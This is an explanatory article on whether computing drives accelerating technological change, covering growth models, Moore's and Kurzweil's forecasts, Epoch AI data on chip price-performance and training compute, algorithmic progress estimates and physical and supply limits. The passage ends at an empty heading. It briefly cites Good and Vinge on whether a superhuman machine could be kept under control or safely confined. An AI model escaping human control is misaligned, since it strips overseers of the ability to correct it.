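# Technological acceleration driven by computing power, its global risks, and the boundary between people and machines

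## What does it mean to say that computing makes technology accelerate?

Accelerating technological change is the idea that technology improves at a rising rate, so that each decade brings more change than the last. Many writers who hold this view see computers as the main cause. Calculating machines have become faster and cheaper for more than a century, engineers use them to design the next machines, and scientists in other fields use them for work that once took far longer. Some writers also predict that such rapid change will create global dangers that are hard to foresee, and that people will eventually merge with their machines.

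Compute is the amount of calculation that someone uses or has available. Researchers count it in FLOP, meaning arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Price-performance is the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, adjusted for inflation. If $1,000 bought a million calculations a second last year and buys two million this year, price-performance has doubled. Data analysis uses calculation to find patterns in recorded observations and to draw estimates or predictions from them. It makes cheap compute useful in fields outside computing, such as genetics or weather forecasting.

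### Four kinds of growth

"Exponential" refers to a specific pattern of growth, though people often use it to mean "fast". It should be distinguished from three other patterns.

| Kind of growth | Rule | A small series | Infinite in finite time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Add the same amount at each step | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | No |
| Exponential | Multiply by the same factor at each step | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | No |
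| Double exponential | The exponent itself grows exponentially | 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 | No |
| Hyperbolic | Each doubling takes a fixed fraction (here half) of the time the last one took | 1 at the start, 2 after 8 years, 4 after 12, 8 after 14, 16 after 15 | Yes, after 16 years |

In exponential growth, the doubling time (how long the quantity takes to double) stays the same. It shrinks in both double exponential and hyperbolic growth, but only hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a definite date. The doubling times in the hyperbolic series are 8, 4, 2 and 1 years and so on, and their total never exceeds 16 years, so infinitely many doublings fit within that time. In the double exponential series, the quantity doubles once in the first step, twice in the second and four times in the third. Each step takes the same amount of time, so the total time grows without limit and the quantity stays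 finite at every date.

One equation covers most of these cases. Suppose a quantity x grows at the rate dx/dt = a·x¹⁺ᵏ, where a is a positive constant. If k is zero, growth is exponential. If k is negative, each gain makes the next one relatively harder, and growth is slower than exponential. If k is even slightly positive, x goes to infinity in finite time. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether progress makes further progress easier. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) reviewed attempts to model such runaway growth and found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

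World population is the best-known case of a hyperbola fitted to real data. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates and calculated that the population would approach infinity on 13 November 2026. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives the best-fitting k as about 1. With that value, the doubling time always equals half the time left before that date. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, reports figures that closely follow this pattern, with the modelled population doubling about every 30 years in 1960, every five years by 2016, and every six months by the end of 2025.

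November 13, 2026 passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact date was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper allowed an error of five and a half years either way. The curve still performed well for three decades. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, says it began to fail around 1993. Cohen attributes the failure to the model not accounting for people choosing to have fewer children. *1960*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander reposted on Slate Star Codex Abridged, adds that biology limits a population to doubling each generation, even in ideal conditions. The curve's good fit over many centuries therefore did not show that the mechanism behind it would last, and the same caution applies to curves of technology.

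### The idea from von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" came into the discussion through an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, in which Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped lay the foundations of computing. They discussed the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people had known them. The wording is Ulam's summary. It includes no rate or mechanism for the acceleration, and it refers to technology in general rather than computers in particular.

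Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, estimated the rate of progress in chips in *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (Electronics, 1965). He looked at the number of components per chip at which each component cost least to make, and found that it had roughly doubled every year. He extended the trend for another ten years, from about 60 components to 65,000 in 1975. The article was mainly about cost, and Moore expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth within five years. The industry achieved nine of the ten doublings, and in 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. In a 2005 Intel interview, he called it a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chip makers had built their plans around the trend because any firm that moved more slowly would fall behind. So "Moore's law"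 partly describes what companies decided to invest in, and no law of physics requires it to continue.

In the same year as Moore's article, the British mathematician I. J. Good described another way technology could accelerate. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Unlike Moore's account, in which human engineers do all the inventing, Good's account needs them only until the first such machine is built. That machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would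 build one before the year 2000, but nobody did.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's idea of an intelligence explosion with von Neumann's term "singularity". Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first printed use of the idea to a magazine column of January 1983. He gave a fuller account ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. There Vinge (1993) treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. Without minds greater than ours, Vinge thought, the world would get a glut of new technology and never properly absorb it.

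Vinge named four routes to a superhuman mind: a computer, a large network together with its users, a very close link between person and computer, and improved human biology. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and he based his predicted date mainly on the steady trend in hardware. He said he would be surprised if such a mind appeared before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He also said the forecast could fail if chips became so complicated that engineers could no longer automate their design. Hardware performance would then level off, leaving very powerful machines but no runaway acceleration.

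### The law of accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil makes the most ambitious version of this claim. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and argues in three steps.

Kurzweil argues that technology accelerates because people use the tools from each stage to create the next, as when engineers design a new computer with the help of the last one. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself begins to rise. Kurzweil grants that any single method, which he calls a paradigm, eventually reaches a limit. Its progress follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then flattening as the method exhausts its potential. But he argues that a new paradigm then takes over, as happened when computing moved from electromechanical calculators through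 relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to follow it.

A small model accompanies the argument. Let V be the computing speed that a unit of money buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. Then dW/dt = a·W, which is plain exponential growth. Next he lets spending on computation, N, grow exponentially as well, so that dW/dt = a·N·W. The growth rate is now a·N, which itself grows exponentially, and the outcome is a double exponential. (The solution printed in the essay contains a slip: it simplifies to an exponent that grows with the square of time, which is slower. The assumptions do lead where Kurzweil says they lead.)

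For evidence Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. By his reading, speed per unit cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The curve he fitted is

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

According to this formula, $1,000 bought about one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and about 2.5 billion a second in 2000. The implied doubling time fell from about four years to just over one year.

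The model's weak point is its assumption that a given amount of computation always adds knowledge in the same proportion. Kurzweil considers his assumptions conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects, so a better circuit and a better processor design together give more than the sum of their gains. But if each advance makes the next harder to find, knowledge might instead grow at a rate proportional to N·W¹⁻ᵈ, for some small positive d. Exponentially growing spending would then produce only ordinary exponential growth in the long run, and growth would drop below exponential once spending stopped rising. We therefore cannot tell from a smooth historical curve of rising speed whether progress sustained itself or depended on people spending more each year.

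*Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from Princeton CITP, explains that a mathematical singularity occurs where the growth rate of a quantity goes to infinity. A double exponential has no such point. Kurzweil concedes that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and that the rupture exists only from the standpoint of people whose understanding can no longer keep up.

### Twenty thousand years in a century

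Kurzweil's most quoted numbers concern technology as a whole. He holds that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. From this he concludes that, measured at the rate of progress in 2000, the world will see a century of progress in 25 years and about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century.

Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives both figures. The first decade, at twice the starting rate, produces 20 years of progress, and the second, at four times, produces 40. The first half of the third, at eight times, produces another 40, for a total of 100 years of progress in 25. Over ten decades, the sum 20 + 40 + 80 + … + 10,240 is 20,460 years.

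This way of counting overstates progress, because it applies each decade's final rate to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the progress made in t years is (10/ln 2) × (2^(t/10) − 1). By this formula, the first 25 years produce about 67 years of progress, and the century produces about 14,800. A hundred years' worth of progress takes about 30 years.

The correction matters much less than the doubling time. If the rate of progress doubled every 20 years instead of every 10, the century would hold about 900 years of progress. If it doubles every 10 years, as Kurzweil assumes, half of the century's progress falls in the 2090s, the decade that people in 2001 knew least about. He infers the ten-year doubling from the shrinking gaps between major innovations, and critics dispute that inference. Nobody can measure a "year of progress" the way they can measure price-performance, with a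 stopwatch and a price list.

### Four claims in one

Kurzweil's own figures show a wide gap between computing and technology as a whole. If the price-performance of computing doubles every year, it rises about a thousandfold in a decade, while he estimates that the overall pace of technology only doubles in that time. The popular story of acceleration treats four separate claims as one, though a person can accept some and reject others.

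The claim that computing power grows exponentially is the easiest to check, because it concerns machines with known speeds and prices. Kurzweil forecast that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 20 million billion calculations a second, his estimate of the capacity of a human brain.

Whether this growth speeds up technology in general depends on how much other fields gain from each doubling of compute. If a field advances by the same amount with each doubling, exponential growth in computing gives it linear progress, with no acceleration. In a field where output rises with the square root of compute, output also grows exponentially, but takes twice as long to double as compute does. Faster chips may change little in fields where the slow part is running a clinical trial or building a factory.

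The claim that acceleration brings new global risks needs different evidence, about whether people's ability to understand and control new technology keeps pace with it. Writers who agreed about acceleration disagreed sharply about the risks. Vinge thought human extinction was possible and did not believe that anyone could safely confine a superhuman machine. Good thought humanity's survival depended on building one early. Kurzweil often appeared in public as the optimist opposite the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted to give up some lines of research altogether. Kurzweil defended Joy's view of what was technically feasible but opposed giving up the research.

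The forecast that people will merge with machines concerns what people will build into themselves and accept. Kurzweil sees a hybrid of biological and nonbiological thinking as the next great stage of evolution. Vinge treated close links between people and computers as one of several routes to superhuman intelligence, though very likely an easier one than building a superhuman mind from scratch. Machines could improve at an accelerating rate without people merging with them, and people could gradually merge with their devices even if technology advanced at a constant pace.

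## How fast is computing power growing, and what drives it?

Moore's law concerns the number of components on a chip, and by that count it has held up well. Intel's 4004, the first commercial microprocessor, had about 2,300 transistors in 1971. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion, spread over two joined pieces of silicon. That is a little over 26 doublings in 53 years, or one every two years, the pace Moore settled on in 1975.

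Buyers care more about how much calculation they get for their money, which researchers can trace back to before the transistor. In a 2007 study of two centuries of computing, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion over calculation by hand, depending on the standard used. Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee (2006) compiled more than a hundred years of records on the storage, transmission and processing of information. All three improved fairly continuously even as one kind of device replaced another, which supports Kurzweil's view that a new method tends to take over when progress in an old one levels off.

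Nordhaus also found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, with much faster progress afterwards. A single jump in the growth rate would make doubling times shorter late in the century than early in it, even without the continuing acceleration that Kurzweil claims.

### Has the doubling time kept shrinking?

Kurzweil estimated that the doubling time of computing price-performance had fallen from three years to one by 2001, and he still put it at one year in *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008). If the curve he fitted in 2001 had held, the doubling time would have fallen to about eleven months by the mid-2020s.

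The research group Epoch AI reports a much slower rate than the roughly 117% a year that Kurzweil's curve requires. According to its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year. Epoch AI based this estimate on the chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, dividing their combined performance by the amount buyers spent on them in constant 2025 dollars.

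Kurzweil plotted performance per dollar for individual famous machines, while Epoch calculates an average weighted by spending on each chip. Epoch includes only the price of the chip or module, not the rest of the server, and uses the peak speed on the specification sheet, which real programs may not reach. It also multiplies operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip gains nothing by doing twice as many operations at half the precision. Most of the spending went to Nvidia, whose prices include a high profit margin. Google's TPU v6e, which Epoch prices at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, delivers about two and a half times the average performance per dollar.

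Three years is also a short period, and growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. A longer comparison evens this out. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, which reached buyers in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the company's P100 from 2016. That is a little over five doublings in nine years, which again gives a doubling time of about 1.7 years. Kurzweil's curve rises nearly 800-fold over the same period, although the growth in 2025 alone might seem to support it.

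Kurzweil also overestimated how much computing power $1,000 would buy. He expected 20 million billion full calculations a second by around 2023. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 million billion one-bit operations a second. Even if every one-bit operation counted as a full calculation, that would be about a fourteenth of his forecast, and the figure for 8-bit operations is less than a hundredth. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 narrows the gap by less than a factor of two. Price-performance has kept growing exponentially, but its doubling time has stopped shrinking, so growth has not followed the double exponential he predicted.

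Peak operations per second may understate what newer chips can do. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, total capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured the usual way grew 2.6-fold. But these figures measure total capacity rather than capacity per dollar, so they do not support Kurzweil's curve.

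### Spending has grown faster than chips have improved

The compute used to train AI models has grown much faster than price-performance. In training, a model learns from data before anyone uses it. Epoch's figures from November 2026 are below.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | about 6.6 months |
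| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |

Spending grows 3.5-fold and the compute each dollar buys grows 1.49-fold, so total compute should grow about 5.2-fold (3.5 × 1.49), close to the fivefold growth that Epoch reports. The close match is partly luck, because the figures cover different periods and the price-performance figure describes chip purchases rather than training runs. Measured in doublings, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and better price-performance for the rest. Spending would still account for most of the growth at any rate of price-performance improvement within Epoch's confidence interval.

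At 49% a year, six years of improvement in chips would have given a developer with a fixed budget about 11 times as much compute. Epoch AI puts the actual increase since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. Developers achieved this by buying better chips, running more of them in parallel, and training for longer.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Total computing power sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT caused a surge in demand for hardware, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, their share of new capacity will double each year, which cannot continue for long.

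### Learning curves

Moore and Kurzweil both treated progress as a function of time. A learning curve instead relates cost to how much of a product people have already made. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time total production doubled. In general form, the cost of the Qth unit is

c(Q) = c₁ × Q⁻ʷ,

where c₁ is the cost of the first unit and w expresses how quickly costs fall with experience.

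Wright's law, which ties progress to cumulative production, and Moore's law, which ties it to time, fit the same data when production grows exponentially, because cumulative output then doubles at regular intervals. Chip production has grown roughly exponentially for decades, so its history provides little evidence for choosing between them. Béla Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared forecasts for 62 technologies and found that Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind.

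A law based on cumulative output and a law based on time would give different forecasts if production growth changed. If the cumulative computing power of all chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year while price-performance grows by 49% a year, then w is ln 1.49 / ln 2.5, or about 0.44, and each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost of computing by about 26%. If output growth then slowed to 1.5-fold a year, price-performance growth would eventually fall to about 19% a year under the output-based law but stay at 49% under the time-based one.

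The recent record does not fit a simple learning curve. Price-performance barely improved during the sales surge of 2023 and improved most in 2025, after sales growth had slowed. The timing of chip generations and Nvidia's pricing probably explain much of this, and three years of data are too few to show whether a learning curve applies. Causation may also run the other way, since cheaper chips attract more buyers. But if production experience does lower costs, spending accounts for more than three quarters of growth, because today's purchases also help make later chips cheaper.

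### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Developers can also get more out of the compute they have. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed for a given level of capability, through better algorithms or better data. The usual name, "algorithmic progress", is slightly misleading because it leaves out data. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from software progress. If a developer uses five times as much compute and finds methods that need half as much for the same result, effective compute rises tenfold.

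Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers measure how much capability has risen, subtract the part that extra compute would have produced on its own, and attribute the remainder to better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to place all the models on a single scale of capability, C. They then assumed that

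C = k × ln F + b,

where F is training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three generations of Llama models. The models within each generation share the same training recipe, so compute explains most of the difference between them. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

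This result depends heavily on k. If k is small, compute explains less of the improvement and algorithms explain more. The annual gain is 4-fold with k taken from the Llama 2 models alone, and 20-fold with k taken from the Llama 3.1 models. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1-fold to 50-fold. They also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, but they did not have enough data to test this.

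Other estimates vary almost as widely. An earlier study, which Epoch summarises in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found a gain of about 3-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. It covered only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) also counts improvements made after pretraining and estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It measures how much less compute a later developer needs to match a level that another has already reached. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the high figure depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had apparently used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look like a large advance beside them.

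These estimates miss some technical progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard to keep ever larger clusters of chips fully occupied. When they succeed, the chips run at the same fraction of their peak speed as before, so an outside observer sees only growth in compute.

### Scale or algorithms?

Epoch AI calls the story of AI progress "dominated by scale". Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, said in a statement of 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress has instead dominated capability growth over the past few years, and that total training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art,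 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less computation than outsiders had usually assumed.

The statement, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, includes Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training (lower is better). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, as 机器之心 reports, yet their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. At OpenAI, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Kaplan attributes such gaps to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the same shift toward later training in February, but noted that more compute in initial training still improves models.

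This evidence shows that larger pretraining runs did not produce every gain. It does not show that algorithms produced the rest, because reinforcement learning also uses compute. The 10²⁶ figure is stronger evidence because it also covers this later training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, an online discussion of the statement. But Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that "most" models may not include Anthropic's largest ones, which could have used more. In a statement that Willison (2025) posted, Anthropic had also said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations and that the company expected future models to be much bigger.

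Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies need it for experiments and generating training data as well as for the final training run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading models and found that compute requirements doubled every year among those that took significant resources to develop. A company could therefore depend more and more on compute even if its training runs didn't get larger.

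The figures from Ho and colleagues are compatible with either view. On their scale, the leading models gain about 0.55 points a year, and better methods would supply about 0.3 points, slightly more than half, if compute stayed constant. But their range for the contribution of methods runs from 0.1 to 0.5 points, which is about a fifth of the total to nearly all of it. If outsiders have overestimated the compute used for Claude, algorithms account for a larger share of its gains than estimates based on the outsiders' figures suggest.

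Treating compute and algorithms as separate contributions may also be a mistake. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models, changing one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test still left the total gain below 100-fold.

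Gundlach and colleagues then repeated the comparison with models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind current language models, had a larger efficiency advantage over the older LSTM design as compute increased. It was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. They project that at 2023 compute levels, the switch to transformers gives a 352-fold gain in efficiency. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data gives a further 3.7-fold gain. Counted in doublings, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain they could reconstruct, and both improve efficiency far more in large training runs than in small ones.

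The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is the baseline. A more efficient type of transformer, which uses only part of its network for each word, appears to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but only because developers keep training larger versions. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer is a constant twofold, so that comparison shows no improvement.

These results are extrapolated from small models. The largest had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, while leading models have many thousands of times more. The study also covers methods only up to 2023, so it leaves out most of the reinforcement learning behind Kaplan's examples. Scarce compute also does not rule out large gains. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company trained in 2.788 million chip-hours while export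 controls limited its access to the best hardware.

A direct test of how much gains from algorithms depend on scale would be to train models with new methods at the old level of compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the gain from algorithms appears to be about 3.3-fold. The company then trains another model with its 2026 methods but only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain without any increase in scale is 2.5-fold.

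Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because companies probably compare each model with one only a few months older, and compute grows little in that time. Training a model with the old methods at the new level of compute would also show what scale achieves alone. If the new methods kept nearly all their advantage at the old scale and the old methods improved little at the new one, Kaplan would be right about recent progress. If the old methods nearly matched the new model when given the same compute, Epoch would be right. If a large advantage appeared only when the new methods were combined with more compute, that would support Gundlach and colleagues. AI companies could run these comparisons with methods they already have, and Davidson has asked them to publish the data.

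## What could bring the growth of computing to an end?

Better chips and higher spending drive the growth of computing, and they face different limits. Physics would allow far more computing than anyone has built, but companies could reach the limits set by money, electricity and construction time within a few years.

### The S-curve

A quantity that grows towards a ceiling often follows an S-curve. The simplest version is the logistic curve,

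x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the date when x reaches half of K. At any moment, x grows at the rate r × (1 − x/K). When x is a thousandth of the ceiling, this rate is only 0.1% below that of a pure exponential, and no measurement of computing is precise enough to show the difference. Two S-curves with ceilings a million-fold apart can therefore fit the same early data.

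A slowdown would also be hard to detect early. Epoch AI's best estimate is that price-performance grows 49% a year, but the confidence interval extends down to 36%. On a logistic curve, growth would fall from 49% to 36% only once price-performance was within about two doublings of its ceiling.

In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), Anders Sandberg fitted S-curves to historical data collected by Koh and Magee. He reports a median of about 20 further orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in operations per second per dollar, and a 95% probability of at least a 100,000-fold improvement. At 49% growth a year, a 100,000-fold improvement would take 29 years, and 20 orders of magnitude would take about 115.

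An earlier working paper, Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), explains the method and shows how sensitive its results are to the data. Sandberg repeatedly drew random samples from the records and fitted an S-curve to each one. In the middle 90% of the curves, computing power in 2100 ranged from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3.0 × 10⁴⁶ million instructions per second per dollar. When he used Nordhaus's records instead, the median fell by about 12 orders of magnitude.

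The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Computing cost floor soon*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that such a curve forces the cost of computing down to a permanent floor. In Sandberg's first version, the cost approached that floor by about 2040. Hanson could imagine costs falling more slowly, but not that they would soon stop falling forever. Sandberg also tried a plain exponential, which has no floor. It gave slower growth for decades because it followed the whole record rather than the speed-up after 2000, and the median date for emulating a human brain moved from 2064 to 2115. Sandberg's fits are fair evidence that computing had not levelled off, but they provide very little information about where the ceiling is.

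### Physical limits

The most distant limit comes from quantum mechanics. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to move from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this rule to a one-kilogram computer that uses all its mass as energy. By E = mc², it would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, but its matter would resemble a small piece of the Big Bang. If single atoms served as bits, Lloyd's figure would fall to about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, compared with about 10¹⁵ for an Nvidia H100 chip.

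Even this bound rules out part of Sandberg's range, because at the top of that range one dollar would buy 3 × 10⁵² instructions a second, the output of more than 50 of Lloyd's computers.

Devices made of ordinary matter fail much earlier. Above about 10¹⁵ transitions a second, the energy involved exceeds that of chemical bonds, and the devices start to break up. Sandberg puts current computers about five orders of magnitude below this limit.

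The speed of light also limits the size of fast computers. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, but only 300 nanometres in the 10⁻¹⁵ seconds that one cycle would take at the switching limit. Parts further apart than that could not exchange signals within a cycle, so a large machine would have to divide its work among parts that run separately. With enough processors adding numbers in pairs, such a machine could sum a billion numbers in about 30 rounds. Dividing the work does not suit calculations in which each step needs the result of the last, such as predicting the orbits of three bodies that attract one another. If 5% of a job has to run in sequence, extra processors can speed it up at most 20-fold.

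Energy per operation matters more for cost. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An H100 uses roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, but each operation erases many bits, so the real gap is smaller than the ratio of these two figures.

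Sandberg's median forecast runs into this limit. In 2100, a dollar's worth of computing would perform 7.7 × 10²⁶ instructions a second, and if each one erased a single bit, it would give off about 2 megawatts of heat. Twenty more orders of magnitude would therefore require reversible computers, which are not yet competitive with ordinary chips. A reversible computer avoids erasing information by keeping enough of it to run each step backwards.

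### The end of Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, chip makers could shrink transistors without making chips hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. A transistor's power use is roughly C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f how often it switches. If engineers divide every dimension and the voltage by s, then C is divided by s, V² is divided by s², and f can be multiplied by s. Each transistor uses 1/s² as much power, and s² times as many fit in the same area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same.

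This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended around 2005. Engineers could not keep lowering the voltage, because transistors leaked too much current when switched off. At a fixed voltage, doubling the density and raising the speed as before would double the heat. Clock speeds stalled at a few billion cycles a second, so manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead.

The energy efficiency of computing improved more slowly after 2000. Jonathan Koomey had found that computations per joule doubled every 1.57 years for about half a century, a trend now called Koomey's law. In 2016, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger reported that the doubling time since 2000 had been about 2.6 years. At that rate, efficiency rises about 14-fold in a decade, compared with about 80-fold at the earlier rate. Some products improved faster than this, and AMD reported that its mobile processors became 31.7 times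 as efficient between 2014 and 2020.

If AI chips follow the slower trend while the computing power sold each year grows 2.5-fold, the electricity needed to run each year's new chips will grow about 1.9-fold a year.

### Power, buildings, chips and data

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Because the operating cost is small next to the upfront cost, the price of electricity matters less than finding a gigawatt of power, roughly what a million American homes use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 26 gigawatts of new data centres a year.

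Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) gives these estimates:

| What a developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
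| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the length of a project. Investors are likely to wait for returns from one expansion before they pay for the next, so longer projects mean slower growth. Compute grows about 2.2-fold a year if a tenfold increase takes three years, and about 1.6-fold if it takes five. Epoch AI estimates that a trillion-dollar cluster would therefore arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

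That slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the forecast, and its spending on compute is now growing threefold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record size for a data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Developers open large sites in stages, which shortens the wait for the first returns.

Chip supply could still limit the growth of computing. High-bandwidth memory, which keeps a model's data close to the processor, accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Chip supply can grow quickly for a while. For example, the computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But once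 existing factories are full, chip production can't increase further until new ones are built.

Training data may run short too. Under the usual rule for balanced training, data should grow with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold each year, data should grow about 2.2-fold. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by only 50% by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the supply. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect high-quality text to run out later this decade. They think more capable models might produce good training data through simulations and interactive environments, though training today's models on their own output risks making them worse. The recent shift towards reinforcement learning already makes developers less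 dependent on human text.

### Why spending has to slow

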